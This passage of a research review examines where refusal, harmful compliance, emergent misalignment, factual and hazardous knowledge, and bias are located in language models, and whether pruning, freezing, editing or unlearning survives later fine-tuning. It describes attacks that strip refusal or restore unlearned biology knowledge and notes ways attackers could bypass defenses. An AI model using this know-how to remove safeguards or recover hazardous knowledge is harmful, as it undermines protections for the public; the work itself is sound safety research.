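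### A control with factual knowledge

Orgad and colleagues tested whether the pruning method would make any ability look separable. They used it to find the weights behind answers to 1,000 trivia questions and pruned those instead. In all three models, factual accuracy and harm scores fell roughly in proportion. The method could remove harmful compliance without damaging factual recall, but not the reverse.

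This shows that the method doesn't separate everything, but it is weaker evidence about how models organize harmful compliance and factual recall. A harmful answer gets a high score only if it is specific, and specific answers require facts. Damage to factual recall would therefore lower the harm score even if the two abilities used entirely different weights. A fairer test would measure the effect on an ability that needs few facts. General recall is also much broader than a single fact or hazardous topic, which researchers have other methods for removing.

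### Short runs of layers

Work from 2024 showed that refusal depends largely on a single direction in activation space. Orgad and colleagues asked whether refusal and harmful compliance are also localized to particular layers. For each behavior, they took the set of weights they had pruned across the whole model and pruned only those in one run of consecutive layers. They counted a run as a match if pruning it gave a harm score within 0.05 of the score after full pruning. They called a matching run localized if it covered no more than a quarter of the model.

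Pruning 5 consecutive layers of Llama's 32 was enough to remove refusal, as was pruning 6 of 48 in the smaller Qwen model and 7 of 64 in the larger one. Pruning only the first or second half of the layers was not enough to remove harmful compliance in any model. In Llama, pruning the 16 layers from the third to the eighteenth matched full pruning, but pruning any eight consecutive layers within that range left the score at 0.61 or higher, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned model. In the Qwen models, pruning even the best run of half the layers was much less effective than full pruning.

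Refusal is therefore localized in layers, while harmful compliance is localized in weights but distributed over layers. Some of this contrast may come from the very different sizes of the edits that the two searches started from. For refusal, Orgad and colleagues used a pruning method from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which removes about 2,600 times as many weights as their own method. Five layers of that edit probably still contain hundreds of times as many pruned weights as the entire edit for harmful compliance.

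### Retraining on 30 harmful examples

To test recovery, Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned pruned and unpruned models on 30 harmful requests with compliant answers, choosing the learning rate that restored the most compliance. When tested on different requests, the pruned models regained much of their harmful compliance, as measured by StrongREJECT.

The actual recovery was smaller than the StrongREJECT scores suggested. Orgad and colleagues read the answers and found that many had the format and vocabulary of a harmful answer but contained nothing usable. When prompted for a poem praising a genocide, for example, the pruned model condemned the genocide instead, yet its poem scored 0.47 on StrongREJECT, while the unpruned model's compliant poem scored only 0.36.

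They therefore had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with harmful intentions. After fine-tuning and with the answers prefilled, the median for the unpruned models was 9. The pruned models recovered substantially but not fully, with lower ratings than the unpruned models and many more between 1 and 4.

Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model about malware, physical harm and the other topics in the test, so most of the knowledge must have survived pruning. This is consistent with the pruned weights controlling whether the model produces harmful answers rather than what it knows. Harmful compliance depended on a tiny set of weights, and removing them did little damage to most other abilities, but brief fine-tuning still restored much of the harmful compliance.

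The reason recovery was incomplete is less clear. Fine-tuning may have failed to replace the missing weights, or the pruned models may have given worse answers because pruning damaged their ability to follow instructions. A control model with the same damage to instruction following but intact weights for harmful compliance could separate these explanations. The experiment also didn't remove a distributed behavior equally thoroughly for comparison, so it can't show whether localization made recovery faster.

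### Pruning before a narrow fine-tune

Pruning was more durable in a test of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice may recommend stealing when a user asks about a troubled marriage. Orgad and colleagues studied this with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports.

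For each topic, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 5,000 examples and scored each weight by how much it contributed to the copy's answers to another 1,000 prompts. They then pruned the highest-scoring weights from the original model, which had not yet learned the bad behavior, and fine-tuned this pruned model on the same 5,000 examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the training topic.

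Pruning lowered the rate of emergent misalignment for every model and topic. Pruning weights found with one topic usually helped with the others too, while pruning random weights of similar size did not help. Removing the weights behind harmful compliance helped only occasionally, so emergent misalignment and harmful compliance seem to depend largely on different weights. Pruning sometimes weakened other abilities. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruning the weights found with the extreme sports topic significantly reduced scores on coding tests.

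After the same fine-tuning, the pruned models still showed the bad behavior on prompts from the training topic about as strongly as unpruned models did. Pruning therefore limited how far the bad behavior spread beyond that topic but did not prevent the models from learning it.

The removal of general misbehavior may have lasted better than the removal of harmful compliance because the fine-tuning data differed. The 30 harmful examples directly trained the behavior that pruning had removed. The 5,000 examples of bad advice covered only one topic, and the model could learn to give that advice without the pruned weights, so training put little pressure on it to rebuild them. Training on bad behavior across many topics might well restore the general misbehavior too, but Orgad and colleagues did not test this.

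### Freezing the weights behind refusal

If fine-tuning removes refusal by changing the weights that produce it, freezing those weights should preserve it. Wei and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Llama2-7B-chat. They had found that about 3% of the weights were critical for safety but not for other abilities, and that removing them made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests. They then froze increasing shares of the model's weights, starting with those most important for safety, and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions, which can weaken refusal even though they contain nothing harmful.

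After fine-tuning on 100 examples with nothing frozen, the model complied with 94% of harmful requests. Compliance stayed at 94% with almost half of the weights frozen and fell only to 89% with two thirds frozen. Freezing helped more when fine-tuning used just ten examples, where freezing the most weights reduced compliance from 53% to 23%. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

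Orgad and colleagues found a much smaller set of weights whose removal also disables refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, this set has almost no overlap (0.02%) with the one found by Wei and colleagues' method. Two almost entirely different sets of weights can each appear necessary for refusal, so a defender who freezes one set leaves the other open to modification.

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026; not the group that planted facts in value vectors) tested whole layers. They fine-tuned six aligned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful data until the models stopped refusing. They then copied activations from each original model into its fine-tuned version, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusal returned. Finally, they went back to the original model, froze every layer up to that depth, and repeated the fine-tuning on the remaining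 layers.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the models with frozen layers refused at most 3% of harmful requests, compared with 91% to 100% before the attack. When the researchers repeated the activation copying on the attacked Llama model, refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28, instead of layer 15. The attack had reduced refusal by changing layers that were not frozen.

Compared with an unrestricted attack, freezing the located layers reduced the share of answers that a separate safety classifier rated unsafe in all six models. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo model, that share fell from 89–95% to 23–63%, depending on the training run. Many of the safer answers included a legal or ethical warning without refusing outright. Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the model produced almost none of this improvement, so the located layers did matter, but freezing them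 was not enough to preserve refusal.

Freezing the located layers protects refusal better against small amounts of harmful data than against large amounts. Llama with these layers frozen still refused at close to its normal rate after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of a larger training set was harmful, the frozen model refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing could therefore help a company whose customers upload a few harmful examples by mistake, but an attacker could get around it by using more.

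### The search for a safety subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models and did not find one. Such a subspace would be a set of directions in weight space that safety uses and other abilities hardly use. Some defenses assume that it exists. If it did, a defender could remove the part of a fine-tuning update that lies in it and keep everything else the model had learned.

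They subtracted each model's weights before alignment training from its weights afterwards, then computed the directions that account for most of the difference. Next they fine-tuned the aligned model on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful examples, and removed the part of the new update that lay along those directions. This reduced both harmfulness and math accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, but reduced accuracy less sharply.

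Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the updates from different kinds of training. The strongest overlap was between harmful training and training on math. If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning and alignment training should mostly change the same directions, since they push the model's behavior in opposite ways. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced activations in overlapping directions. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning.

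This result is compatible with the finding that pruning 0.001% of the weights sharply reduces harmful compliance, though the two seem to conflict. Ponkshe and colleagues examined the leading directions, along which training changes a model most, and a small set of scattered weights or a single weak direction would hardly show up among them. Unlike the pruning method, theirs didn't explicitly set aside what ordinary tasks need. Their models also had between 1 and 7 billion parameters, sizes at which Orgad and colleagues found that harmful compliance was either inseparable or separable only with damage to other abilities. So the evidence counts against defenses that filter updates by their leading directions, but it doesn't show that safety-related behaviors are distributed in every sense.

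### How soon compliance appears

Models that refuse equally often can differ in how quickly harmful fine-tuning makes them comply. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with modified versions of three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The modified models refused harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals, but their middle-layer activations on those requests resembled those of a model trained to comply.

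Under the same harmful fine-tuning, all three modified models reached 80% compliance by step 5, the first step at which compliance was measured. The originals took 10, 17 and 25 steps on average. The modified models also became compliant sooner when the fine-tuning data came from a source not used to build them. Small deliberate changes to the activations revealed a difference between the original and modified models that a fixed probe, a simple classifier trained on the originals' activations, had not detected.

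This fits the results from Kodama and colleagues' small networks, in which the amount of surviving structure predicted recovery better than the outputs did. But Jiang and colleagues built their models specifically to comply after a small internal change, so it is unsurprising that they were easy to retrain. When they examined four aligned models that developers had released, none showed a large vulnerability of this kind. The experiment shows that two models can look equally safe but differ in how quickly fine-tuning makes them comply with harmful requests. It does not show that such differences are common.

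### Repairing lost refusal

Refusal can also return after an attack has removed it, and how easily it returns seems to depend on the type of attack. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) compared three types on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: removing the refusal direction, supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. All three made the models almost completely compliant.

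Kabir and Tiganj then tried to repair each model by restoring its activations along the original refusal direction and changing nothing else. This brought back much of the refusal in models that had lost only that direction. The repair worked partly after reinforcement learning and essentially not at all after supervised fine-tuning, which had also changed the models' internal representations the most. Localized losses of refusal were therefore easier to repair than distributed ones.

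That result depends heavily on the repair method, because restoring a direction naturally works best in a model that has lost only that direction. Kabir and Tiganj also tested only two models, didn't repeat the training with different random seeds, and used quite different training settings for the two kinds of fine-tuning. Those settings may partly explain why supervised fine-tuning did more damage.

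A little more training can restore refusal lost through fine-tuning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studied models that had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples fully restored refusal after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Starting the answer with a fixed piece of text also restored some refusal without any training, so the models must have kept much of what refusal requires. The harmless data probably did less damage than Kabir and Tiganj's harmful examples, so the two studies don't directly conflict.

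Other repairs focus on a small part of the model. *SLDR* (2026) found that only a few layers have a large effect on refusal, and it retrains those layers after an attack. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the fine-tuned weights. Lee and colleagues restored refusal in four models after short attacks by removing the two strongest directions of the attack's weight change. But on Llama-3.1-8B, this repair worked less well after ordinary changes to the training setup, and an attacker who knew about it could defeat it by spreading the change over more directions.

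## Factual and hazardous knowledge: editing where it seems to be stored

Orgad and colleagues could not prune factual recall on its own, but a single fact or hazardous topic is much narrower. Researchers have spent years trying to find where a trained model stores such knowledge so they can edit it there.

### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching for locating facts. Researchers give a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to its representation of the words "The Space Needle". In one example, this reduces the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copy activations from the undisturbed run back in, a few layers at a time, and measure

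tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and restored activations) − p(Seattle, with noise).

A large effect suggests that information about the fact passes through those layers. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effect in fairly early feedforward blocks, so they designed an editing method, ROME, that rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix in one of those blocks.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the tracing result for a particular fact predicts the best layer for editing it. They chose 652 facts that the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J completed correctly, then used ROME to replace each answer with a false one. They did this at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit as

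rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer.

Edits did not work better at layers with larger tracing effects for the fact being edited. They should have if the best place to edit a fact were the place where the model stores it. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

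Part of this result may be a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals. One goal was to erase the fact by making the correct answer less likely, and knowing where the fact is stored ought to be especially useful for that. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, which left more for tracing to explain, yet tracing effects added at most 3.2 percentage points.

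Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from several others. Each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh those of five or ten others. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the model, but editing requires knowing where a change would alter the answer.

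They measured the answers immediately after each edit and did not retrain the models. If their explanation is right, an edit in the wrong layer can work while leaving the original fact in place, and fine-tuning might easily undo such an edit. Location could therefore still affect how easily fine-tuning restores the fact, even though it didn't predict how well the edit worked at first.

Causal tracing also has a weakness as a test of storage, because the model that receives the restored activations already knows the fact, and its later layers might supply the answer themselves. *TULIP* (2026) avoids this by patching activations into a model that never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, this model could produce the answer from the patched activations as well as a model that had learned the fact. The earlier layers must therefore form the fact, while the later ones only turn it into an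 answer, and unlearning should remove only the first step. The boundary between the two steps varied widely across inputs, so a map averaged over many facts may be wrong for any particular one.

*Where Identity Lives* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also distinguishes the parts involved in producing an answer from the parts where one can edit the stored knowledge. It supplements causal tracing with a test that transplants weights between models.

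### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Guo and colleagues had already tested whether editing the stage that looks up a fact works better than editing the stage that reads it out. Their experiments are the main evidence that the right kind of localization makes unlearning more robust.

Guo and colleagues use "output tracing" for methods that score components by their effect on the final answer, such as causal tracing and attribution patching. These methods tend to give high scores to components that turn information already present into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the feedforward blocks that add a fact to the model's representation of its subject, for example by adding "basketball" to the representation of a player's name.

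They used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play baseball, basketball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations. Probe accuracy rose sharply from layer 2 to layer 7 in Gemma-7B and from layer 2 to layer 8 in the other two models, so they chose the feedforward blocks in those layers.

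This approach doesn't work for CounterFact, a dataset of facts whose answers don't fall into a few categories. For those facts, the researchers first found the components that directly affected the answer, then the feedforward blocks that most influenced the answer through those components.

They then fine-tuned only the selected components, using a loss that also preserved other facts and general text. The lookup, output-tracing and random selections all contained the same number of weights. For comparison, they trained all the feedforward blocks or the whole model.

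The table gives the share of questions for which the models still chose the correct sport after being made to forget which athletes play basketball, so lower is better.

| Components trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Found by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% |
| All feedforward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% |
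| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Training the components found by attribution patching appeared to remove the facts completely, but changing the question format brought most of the answers back. Editing the lookup stage removed almost all the facts in the original format and worked best on multiple choice, where training the whole model worked nearly as well. The lookup edit also damaged general ability slightly less, with an MMLU score of 61.3% compared with 59.5% for the whole-model edit.

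For the relearning attack, Guo and colleagues trained models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the models on the correct sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned when they had edited components found by causal tracing, compared with about 20% when they had edited the lookup stage. If that 20% is plain accuracy, it is below the one third expected from guessing among three sports, so the models were probably still giving many of the wrong answers they were trained to give.

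In the appendix, Guo and colleagues describe the results of training the whole model, all the feedforward blocks, or random components as "competitive" with the lookup edit under this attack. The experiment is therefore good evidence that editing components found by causal tracing makes recovery easier, but only weak evidence that editing the lookup stage makes recovery harder than editing without localization.

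The relearning evidence also comes from a single task. On CounterFact, the attack restored at most 7% of the accuracy after any edit, so it was too weak to distinguish the edits. When Guo and colleagues edited models to say that every athlete in one sport plays golf, the attack fully reversed every edit. In that case, a model retrained on half of the athletes labeled as basketball players can generalize that label to the rest.

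Guo and colleagues also looked for the original facts inside the edited models. They trained probes on athletes whose sports they had not changed, then applied the probes to athletes whose sports they had changed. After output-tracing edits, the probes still identified the original sport in early layers with almost 100% accuracy. They identified it least often after lookup edits.

This supports their explanation, but the test favors lookup edits because they were all in fairly early layers, and a change in a late layer can't affect the activations in earlier ones. In Gemma-2-9B, training the whole model or random feedforward blocks did about as well as the lookup edit on this test. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that the output-tracing edits left usable knowledge behind.

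The number of weights changed doesn't seem to explain the difference between the edits. In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues learned which weights to set to zero instead of fine-tuning them, and compared edits of equal size. Zeroing weights in the lookup stage still gave the most robust forgetting when the question format changed.

### What unlearning leaves in place

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied which internal changes make a model appear to forget. They used DPO or gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B-Instruct forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored different parts of the models to their original state, five consecutive layers at a time.

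On their account, the value vectors in the feedforward blocks store knowledge, the coefficients that multiply them determine how much of it the model retrieves, and attention carries the information to where the model needs it. Hong and colleagues restored each of these separately and measured

recovery score = 1 − (error after restoration) / (error before restoration),

where the error is the mean squared difference from the original model's raw scores for the next token. A score of 1 means that the original output has fully returned. This is an early measure of unlearning depth, meaning how far unlearning changes a model's internals as well as its answers.

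Restoring the value vectors had almost no effect, with scores below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention outputs in the middle or later layers raised the score to at least 0.3. Restoring the coefficients in just the last two or three layers raised it to 0.8 or more, and restoring both coefficients and attention brought it above 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning had disabled retrieval while leaving the stored knowledge in place.

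The first result isn't enough to show this. A value vector has little effect when its coefficient is close to zero, so restoring it might achieve nothing even if unlearning had damaged it. The stronger evidence is that restoring the other parts brought back nearly the original output while the unlearned models kept their own value vectors. This would be very unlikely if unlearning had substantially rewritten the relevant vectors.

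But the objection to causal tracing in *TULIP* applies here too. The restored coefficients came from the original model, which may already have retrieved the answer by the last few layers. The value vectors in those layers might only turn that answer into words, and a model that never learned the fact might be able to do the same. Applying the same patch to such a model would show how much of the recovery came from knowledge in the unlearned model and how much came from the patch.

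Tests from August 2026 provide more direct evidence that unlearned models keep hazardous knowledge. A researcher examined six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each modified by a different unlearning method aimed at the knowledge behind the WMDP biology questions. Two of the methods added a regularizer called ILU to RMU or NPO.

The models may have scored low because they refused to give answers they still knew. The researcher could cleanly remove a refusal direction only from the model unlearned with RMU and ILU. Removing it reduced that model's refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not restore the biology knowledge. The 95% confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points, so refusal was not suppressing the knowledge in that model.

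The researcher then tried a separate direction for each unlearned model, calculated as the average difference between that model's activations and the original model's on text about the forgotten topic. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the models on grade-school math problems. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions and the change in MMLU score after the math training. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The starting scores in the two tests differed by at most 0.3 points.

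| Unlearning method | Before | Direction removed | After math training | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 69.5% | −3.3 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 57.8% | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.6% | 56.4% | 49.3% | −1.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2% | No confirmed recovery | 44.3% | +2.4 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | No confirmed recovery | 54.1% | +29.8 |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 34.9% | 42.1% | 40.4% | −6.2 |

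Grade-school math problems teach a model nothing about pathogens, so most of the knowledge must have survived RMU. Removing one direction also restored more than half of the lost accuracy without any training, while removing random directions did not. RMU pushes activations toward a single random direction, so its effect is unsurprisingly easy to reverse this way. The edit was localized in activation space, but the biology knowledge may not have been.

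The results for the other methods are harder to interpret. Gradient difference had reduced the model's MMLU score to the level of guessing, and math training restored much of the model's general ability along with its biology score. Both NPO models wrote incoherent text, so their higher scores may reflect only a change in which answer letter they preferred.

Fewer than half of the recovered answers from the two RMU models looked genuine when their reasoning was checked, but only 60% to 63% of the answers that had been correct all along passed the same check. Damage from unlearning, rather than lucky guessing, therefore explains much of the poor reasoning.

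### Attention heads and training against relearning

In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026), Tian and Zhou use localization to make RMU harder to reverse. Their method combines a search for important attention heads with training meant to resist relearning. Either part could account for an improvement, so the two need separate tests.

To find the heads, Tian and Zhou freeze the weights of Zephyr-7B and learn multipliers for the outputs of its attention heads. They train the multipliers to improve the model's predictions of hazardous text, with a penalty that discourages unnecessary changes. They then select the heads whose multipliers changed most.

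Next, they alternate ordinary RMU with a step that adds small perturbations to the outputs of the selected heads and adjusts these perturbations to make the unlearned model behave like the original again. The perturbations are meant to simulate an attack, so that the model learns to unlearn in a way that withstands them. But Tian and Zhou also write that the RMU step does not involve the perturbations, which leaves it unclear how the perturbations make the weights more robust.

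For the attack, they fine-tuned the unlearned models on up to 50 texts from the forget set. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, converted from the paper's unlearning scores. The original model scored 64.6%.

| Unlearning method | Before attack | 10 texts | 20 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.1% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 63.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 27.9% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
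| Gradient ascent with perturbations | 31.6% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 62.6% |
| Tian and Zhou's full method | 29.9% | 33.3% | 45.4% | 57.8% |

The full method clearly slowed recovery, but about 80% of the lost accuracy had returned after 50 texts. Adding perturbations to gradient ascent also helped against small attacks, although most of that benefit was gone by the end. Tian and Zhou perturbed all layers in that comparison without selecting heads, so perturbation training can slow recovery without localization.

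They also tested the choice of heads directly, by perturbing random heads or all heads in the layer that RMU edits.

| Heads perturbed | Before attack | 25 texts | 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected heads | 29.9% | 46.6% | 57.8% |
| Random 25% | 30.8% | 54.9% | 61.8% |
| Random 50% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 59.9% |
| Random 75% | 35.7% | 47.8% | 59.7% |
| All heads | 36.1% | 45.2% | 56.9% |

Perturbing all heads gave slightly better resistance to relearning than perturbing only the selected ones, but the initial unlearning was weaker. Selecting heads therefore isn't necessary for resistance, and seems to help mainly with the trade-off between resistance and initial unlearning. Tian and Zhou don't report how many heads they selected, so it is hard to know which random baseline is fairest.

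The method had no advantage over RMU when the fine-tuning text was unrelated to biology. After 500 samples of Wikipedia text, accuracy was 31.5% for RMU and 31.9% for the full method. This apparent robustness probably depends on the attack, because RMU failed under math training in the August tests, though on a different base model. RMU also withstood fine-tuning better in Tian and Zhou's experiments than in earlier work, which they attribute to attacking with ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions.

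### Circuits that move during training

As in Kapelko's experiment, a map of a model may become outdated once training begins. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B during fine-tuning. A circuit here is a small set of connected components that approximately reproduces the model's behavior on a task. To measure how far a circuit had moved, they added up the changes in how strongly each connection affected the output:

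circuit distance = sum over all connections of |effect after training − effect before training|.

Circuits changed substantially, even for a task the models already performed well. Connections involving attention changed more than those involving feedforward blocks. Chen and colleagues relate this to earlier work linking attention to skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and feedforward blocks to factual knowledge.

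They then compared three ways of fine-tuning on arithmetic while trying to preserve performance on a science exam. They trained all components, only the 800 in the original circuit, or 800 random ones. Both restricted versions did better than training everything, but training the circuit worked no better than training random components. The benefit seems to have come from training fewer components rather than from knowing which ones mattered at the start.

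In another experiment, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model, located its circuit afterwards, then returned to the original weights and trained only the components in that circuit. This gave substantially better results, which suggests that localization failed in the first experiment because the circuit was out of date. However, the method requires a full training run just to choose the components.

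They argue that localization appears more successful in unlearning because factual knowledge depends mainly on feedforward blocks, which change less during training. Their own unlearning results support this only modestly. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions fell to 26.4% when they trained the original circuit, 28.4% when they trained random components and 31.5% when they trained everything. The circuit's two-point advantage over random components is small, but it is larger than the 0.3-point difference they found when removing the ability to continue repeated patterns, as their argument implies it should be.

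These comparisons measure forgetting, not recovery. But a relearning attack is also fine-tuning, so it may move the circuit again. A defense that protects only the original location could then fail in the same way that freezing the layers behind refusal did.

### When localization after training has helped

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) provides a second case in which localization may have slowed recovery. The method edits directions inside the feedforward weights instead of selecting whole components to fine-tune. It uses a sparse autoencoder to split each value vector into features, then selects those most closely associated with words about the unwanted concept. In the value vectors where those features are strong, it sets them to negative values and rebuilds the vectors.

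They tested this on eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. For the relearning attack, they fine-tuned the models on text about each concept, excluding passages that contained answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. ELM trains a small adapter to change the model's output, while MEMIT and AlphaEdit directly edit the weights associated with particular facts.

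| Method | Gemma-2-2B, erased | Gemma-2-2B, after attack | Llama-3.1-8B, erased | Llama-3.1-8B, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method | 14.3% | 51.5% | 7.7% | 65.4% |
| RMU | 21.8% | 79.4% | 8.3% | 93.2% |
| ELM | 15.0% | 85.4% | 21.2% | 103.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.1% | 52.1% | 24.5% | 100.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5% | 79.5% | 73.6% | 102.3% |

The comparison with RMU on Llama is the most informative because RMU and the new, more precise method initially lowered accuracy by almost the same amount and preserved general ability about equally well. After the attack, the model edited with RMU regained nearly all of its original accuracy, while the model edited with the new method was still missing a third. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted the attack about as well as the new method, but it had also reduced the MMLU score to 57% of its original value, so general damage may have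 limited the model's recovery.

Erasure worked better when the selected features matched the concept more closely (the correlation between match and remaining accuracy was −0.72), and it worked less well for uranium, which lacked clear features. No comparison made the same kind of edit to unrelated features, so some of the robustness may come from editing the weights directly and pushing features below zero rather than from choosing the right location.

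In both of the more successful cases, researchers looked for the parts that represent the knowledge instead of those that most affect the answer. That seems to be the most useful kind of localization after training. Localization based on the output did not help Hase and colleagues choose where to edit a fact, and in Guo and colleagues' relearning test it was worse than no localization. Lee and colleagues knew which value vectors held planted facts, but this did not help them separate those facts from other knowledge. They did not test relearning.

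The advantage of localized over unlocalized editing is still uncertain. Guo and colleagues compared editing the lookup stage with editing random components under the same attack and found a small difference. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a larger advantage over other methods, but they did not test random components, and half or more of the original accuracy still returned. *Beyond Data Filtering* presents stronger evidence of durability for Selective Gradient Masking, but that method chooses where to store the material before the model learns it.

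Hazardous knowledge may be harder to locate than the facts in most of these experiments. A topic such as virology contains many facts, and if the boundary between forming a fact and reading it out varies as much as *TULIP* suggests, editing one set of layers is unlikely to work for all of them.

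## Bias and toxic language: localized circuits that shift under training

Bias is even less like a single fact than hazardous knowledge is. It appears as a difference between a model's answers to matched prompts, such as two that differ only in a nationality or a pronoun, so removing it means evening out probabilities rather than deleting an answer. Researchers have still traced several biases to particular connections, attention heads or layers. But they mostly tested these locations by changing activations while the model ran, so they had no edited weights on which to test whether fine-tuning restores the bias. The evidence on where bias is located and the evidence on whether it returns therefore come mostly from different experiments.

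### Finding the connections behind a biased completion

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for the connections behind demographic and gender bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. Their method, edge attribution patching, needs pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens. In one pair, the clean prompt is "Afghan people are so" and the corrupted prompt is "Emirati people are so", chosen because the models showed no bias towards that nationality.

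They first measure bias by taking the model's ten most probable next words and adding up the probabilities of those that make the sentence positive, according to a sentiment classifier. For gender bias, they instead add up the probabilities of male words after prompts such as "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded".

Next, they run the model on both prompts and record what each component sends to later ones. Activation patching could test the connections one at a time, but GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them in this analysis. Edge attribution patching instead estimates how much each swap would change the bias score, using only two forward passes and one backward pass. For a connection from component A to component B, the estimate is

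score(A → B) = |g_B · (a_clean − a_corrupted)|,

where a is A's output on each prompt and g_B is the gradient of the bias score at B. A connection scores high if its signal differs between the two prompts and the bias score is sensitive to that difference.

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, used the same method to study us-versus-them bias, the tendency to continue text about "we" more positively than text about "they". They tested the two GPT-2 models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B on 660 prompts such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". Their main corrupted version replaces "liberals" with "abc".

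### How few connections carry the bias

Both groups conclude that bias is localized in a small set of connections, but their results support this less strongly than they claim. To lower the bias score by 90%, Chandna and colleagues had to remove the top 40% of connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, and the top 60% in GPT-2 Large. If these are shares of all connections, 40% of GPT-2 Small is about 13,000 connections. By comparison, pruning about 0.001% of a model's weights sharply reduces harmful compliance. The bias score also counts only the probability of positive (or male) words, so a model too damaged to favor any particular word would score as unbiased.

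When Prama and colleagues removed the top 5% of connections in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3, the attribution score fell by at least 90%, but that score is the same estimate they used to rank the connections. Bias in the models' predictions fell by 3% to 36%, depending on the model, when they patched the top 1% of connections, and by 15% to 35% when they patched the top 10%. Keeping only the 30 highest-scoring connections wasn't enough to reproduce the bias either, since the bias score then differed from the full model's by 61% to 86% of the full model's value.

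The high-scoring connections cluster in certain layers, but the layers differ between studies of the same model. In GPT-2 Small, Chandna and colleagues found most of them in layers 2 to 6, while Prama and colleagues found a peak around layers 8 and 9. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, measured how individual neurons affect gender stereotypes about professions and found the strongest effects in the first two layers, including the word embeddings. The three studies used different biases, prompts and methods, so their results need not agree. But someone who wanted to remove "bias" from GPT-2 Small would not know which layers to edit.

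Chandna and colleagues found almost no overlap between the top connections for demographic bias and those for gender bias. Even within demographic bias, adding "As expected," to the start of the prompt changed most of the top connections. The connections for gender bias were more consistent, overlapping substantially between prompts about a mistake and prompts about a miracle. A circuit found with one sentence pattern may therefore reflect that pattern as much as the bias.

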